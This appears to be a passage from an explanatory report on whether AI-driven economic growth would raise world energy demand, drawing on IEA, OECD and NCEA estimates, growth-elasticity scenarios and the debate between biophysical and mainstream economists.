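AI could also raise energy demand indirectly. If it makes workers more productive, people will have more money to spend on travel, larger homes and manufactured goods, all of which take energy. In this case AI progress would cause growth in energy demand rather than depend on it.

The IEA says in a summary that an AI-driven boost to growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. The full report gives a lower range of 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ. The summary's range is close to the report's range for extra economic output, 1.3% to 3.8%, so the two may have been mixed up.

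Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supplied the output figures. They started from experiments in which AI made people faster at tasks such as writing and programming. They then estimated each industry's gain in each country and traced the effects through trade. The IEA put the extra output into its energy models for each major economy. Energy demand rose by less than output because much of the growth would come in services and in rich countries, where higher incomes add relatively little to energy use.

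The IEA's direct and indirect estimates for 2035 are very different in size:

| Effect of AI or data centres in 2035 | Change in world energy demand |
|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres | 2.5 to 6 EJ in total |
| Extra economic growth from AI | 6 to 19 EJ more |
| Known uses of AI to save energy, widely adopted | About 14 EJ less |

AI-driven growth could therefore add about three times as much energy demand as all the electricity that data centres use, but this effect is far less certain. The IEA leaves both the growth effect and the savings out of its main scenarios, and warns against adding the three rows together. The savings depend on factories, buildings and transport companies adopting AI widely within ten years, and cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them. In rich countries, where the IEA expects energy demand to fall, the high estimate for growth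 would be just enough to keep demand level. The IEA also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

*The Rise of AI*, a study by NCEA, a US think tank that opposes policies to replace fossil fuels, makes a stronger version of the argument. If AI restored US productivity growth to its long-run average, it would add $10 trillion to economic output over a decade. NCEA estimates that the extra wealth would lead people to use energy equal to about five billion barrels of oil, which it says is far more than AI itself would need.

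Its own figures don't support that comparison. Five billion barrels hold about 30 EJ, or 3 EJ a year over the decade. But NCEA also expects new digital demand to reach as much as 1,000 TWh a year by the early 2030s, mostly from gas plants. That is 3.6 EJ of electricity, or about 8 EJ of fuel if gas generates all of it. In the United States, where so many of the world's data centres are, the direct effect could easily be larger.

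### What much faster growth would need

The OECD's estimates assume that AI remains a useful tool, but some economists have considered what would happen if it could do nearly all human work. In one scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), which the IEA report cites, artificial general intelligence leads to economic growth of 18% a year. At that rate, output would grow more than fivefold in a decade.

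The effect on energy demand depends on how closely energy use follows output. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage rise in energy use that goes with a 1% rise in output. According to the IEA's full report, world energy demand has grown by 1.9% a year since 2000 and the economy by 3.3%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.58. The six-fold rise in energy use and 14-fold rise in output since 1950 give about 0.68. The IEA's results for 2035 imply almost the same figure.

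| Elasticity | Energy growth if output grows 18% a year | World energy supply after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.4% a year | 1.1× |
| 0.25 | 4% a year | 1.5× |
| 0.58 (since 2000) | 10% a year | 2.6× |
| 0.68 (since 1950) | 12% a year | 3.1× |
| 1 | 18% a year | 5.2× |

If past patterns hold, growth of this kind would require two and a half to three times today's energy supply within ten years. To grow at 18% a year while its energy supply grew at 1.4%, the world would have to cut the energy used per unit of output by 14% a year (first row of the table), compared with about 1.4% a year since 2000.

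Past patterns may be a poor guide to such an economy. If most of the new output were software, medical discoveries and advice, elasticity could be much lower. If AI ran factories that built robots and more factories, it could be close to 1. That economy would also have a great deal of machine labour for building solar plants and transmission lines. So very fast AI-driven growth would probably require energy supply to grow rapidly, but it might also make that increase in supply possible.

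### Whether growth of any kind needs energy

Biophysical economists study the economy as a physical system that turns energy and materials into goods and waste. They argue that growth has always depended on using more energy, and that ingenuity cannot change this. Every product takes physical work to make and move, and the people who provide services need food, buildings and transport. On this view, a services economy depends on mines, farms and factories, some of them in other countries.

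Mainstream economists usually treat energy as one input among many. Because firms spend much less on it than on labour, economists give it a small role in standard models of growth and attribute most of the rise in output per worker to capital and better technology.

In 2005, Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr used a century of US data to test whether useful work could help explain economic growth. Useful work is the part of raw energy that turns wheels, heats metal or lights rooms after losses. When they added it to capital and labour, their model explained US growth up to about 1975 without an unexplained contribution from technology. Much of what economists had called technical progress appeared to be improvements in engines, furnaces and power stations. After 1975, output grew somewhat faster than the model predicted, and they suggested information technology as one possible reason.

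The best evidence that growth does not require more energy comes from rich countries over the past two decades. Energy use per person there peaked in the mid-2000s and has since fallen by 15%, according to the IEA report, while output per person has risen by a quarter. Energy use per unit of output has therefore fallen by about a third. Moving factories abroad accounts for some of this, but it cannot explain why energy use per unit of output has also fallen for the world as a whole.

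Ayres and Warr's result also doesn't show whether useful work causes growth or results from it. Richer societies buy more machines and use more energy to run them, so useful work and output would rise together even if something else drove growth.

Economists and biophysical economists disagree largely because they measure different things. A country that replaces coal power with solar can cut its total energy supply without losing electricity. Economists can point to falling energy use per unit of output, and biophysical economists can answer that useful work has not fallen. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found support for both. Output had often grown faster than materials use and carbon emissions, but they did not find the same pattern for measures close to useful work.

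Both sides can therefore accept that primary energy use might level off for some decades while the economy grows, as electric motors and solar panels replace engines and boilers that waste most of their fuel. They disagree about what happens once those savings run out. The strong biophysical claim, that output can't grow at all without more primary energy, fits badly with the record of rich countries, but no example at world scale supports the opposite claim that the world economy can grow indefinitely on a fixed supply.

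AI doesn't obviously help the economists' case, even though it produces only information. Epoch AI's 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year and uses 7.1 TWh, so to break even it has to earn about 33 cents per megajoule of electricity, or 15 cents per megajoule of fuel if the electricity came from gas plants. The world economy produces about $117 trillion a year from 600 EJ, or roughly 20 cents per megajoule. By this rough measure, which leaves out the energy used to make the chips, AI needs about as much energy per dollar as the rest of the economy. It would produce more value per megajoule if customers paid far more than the service costs, or if it helped other industries produce more with the energy they already use.
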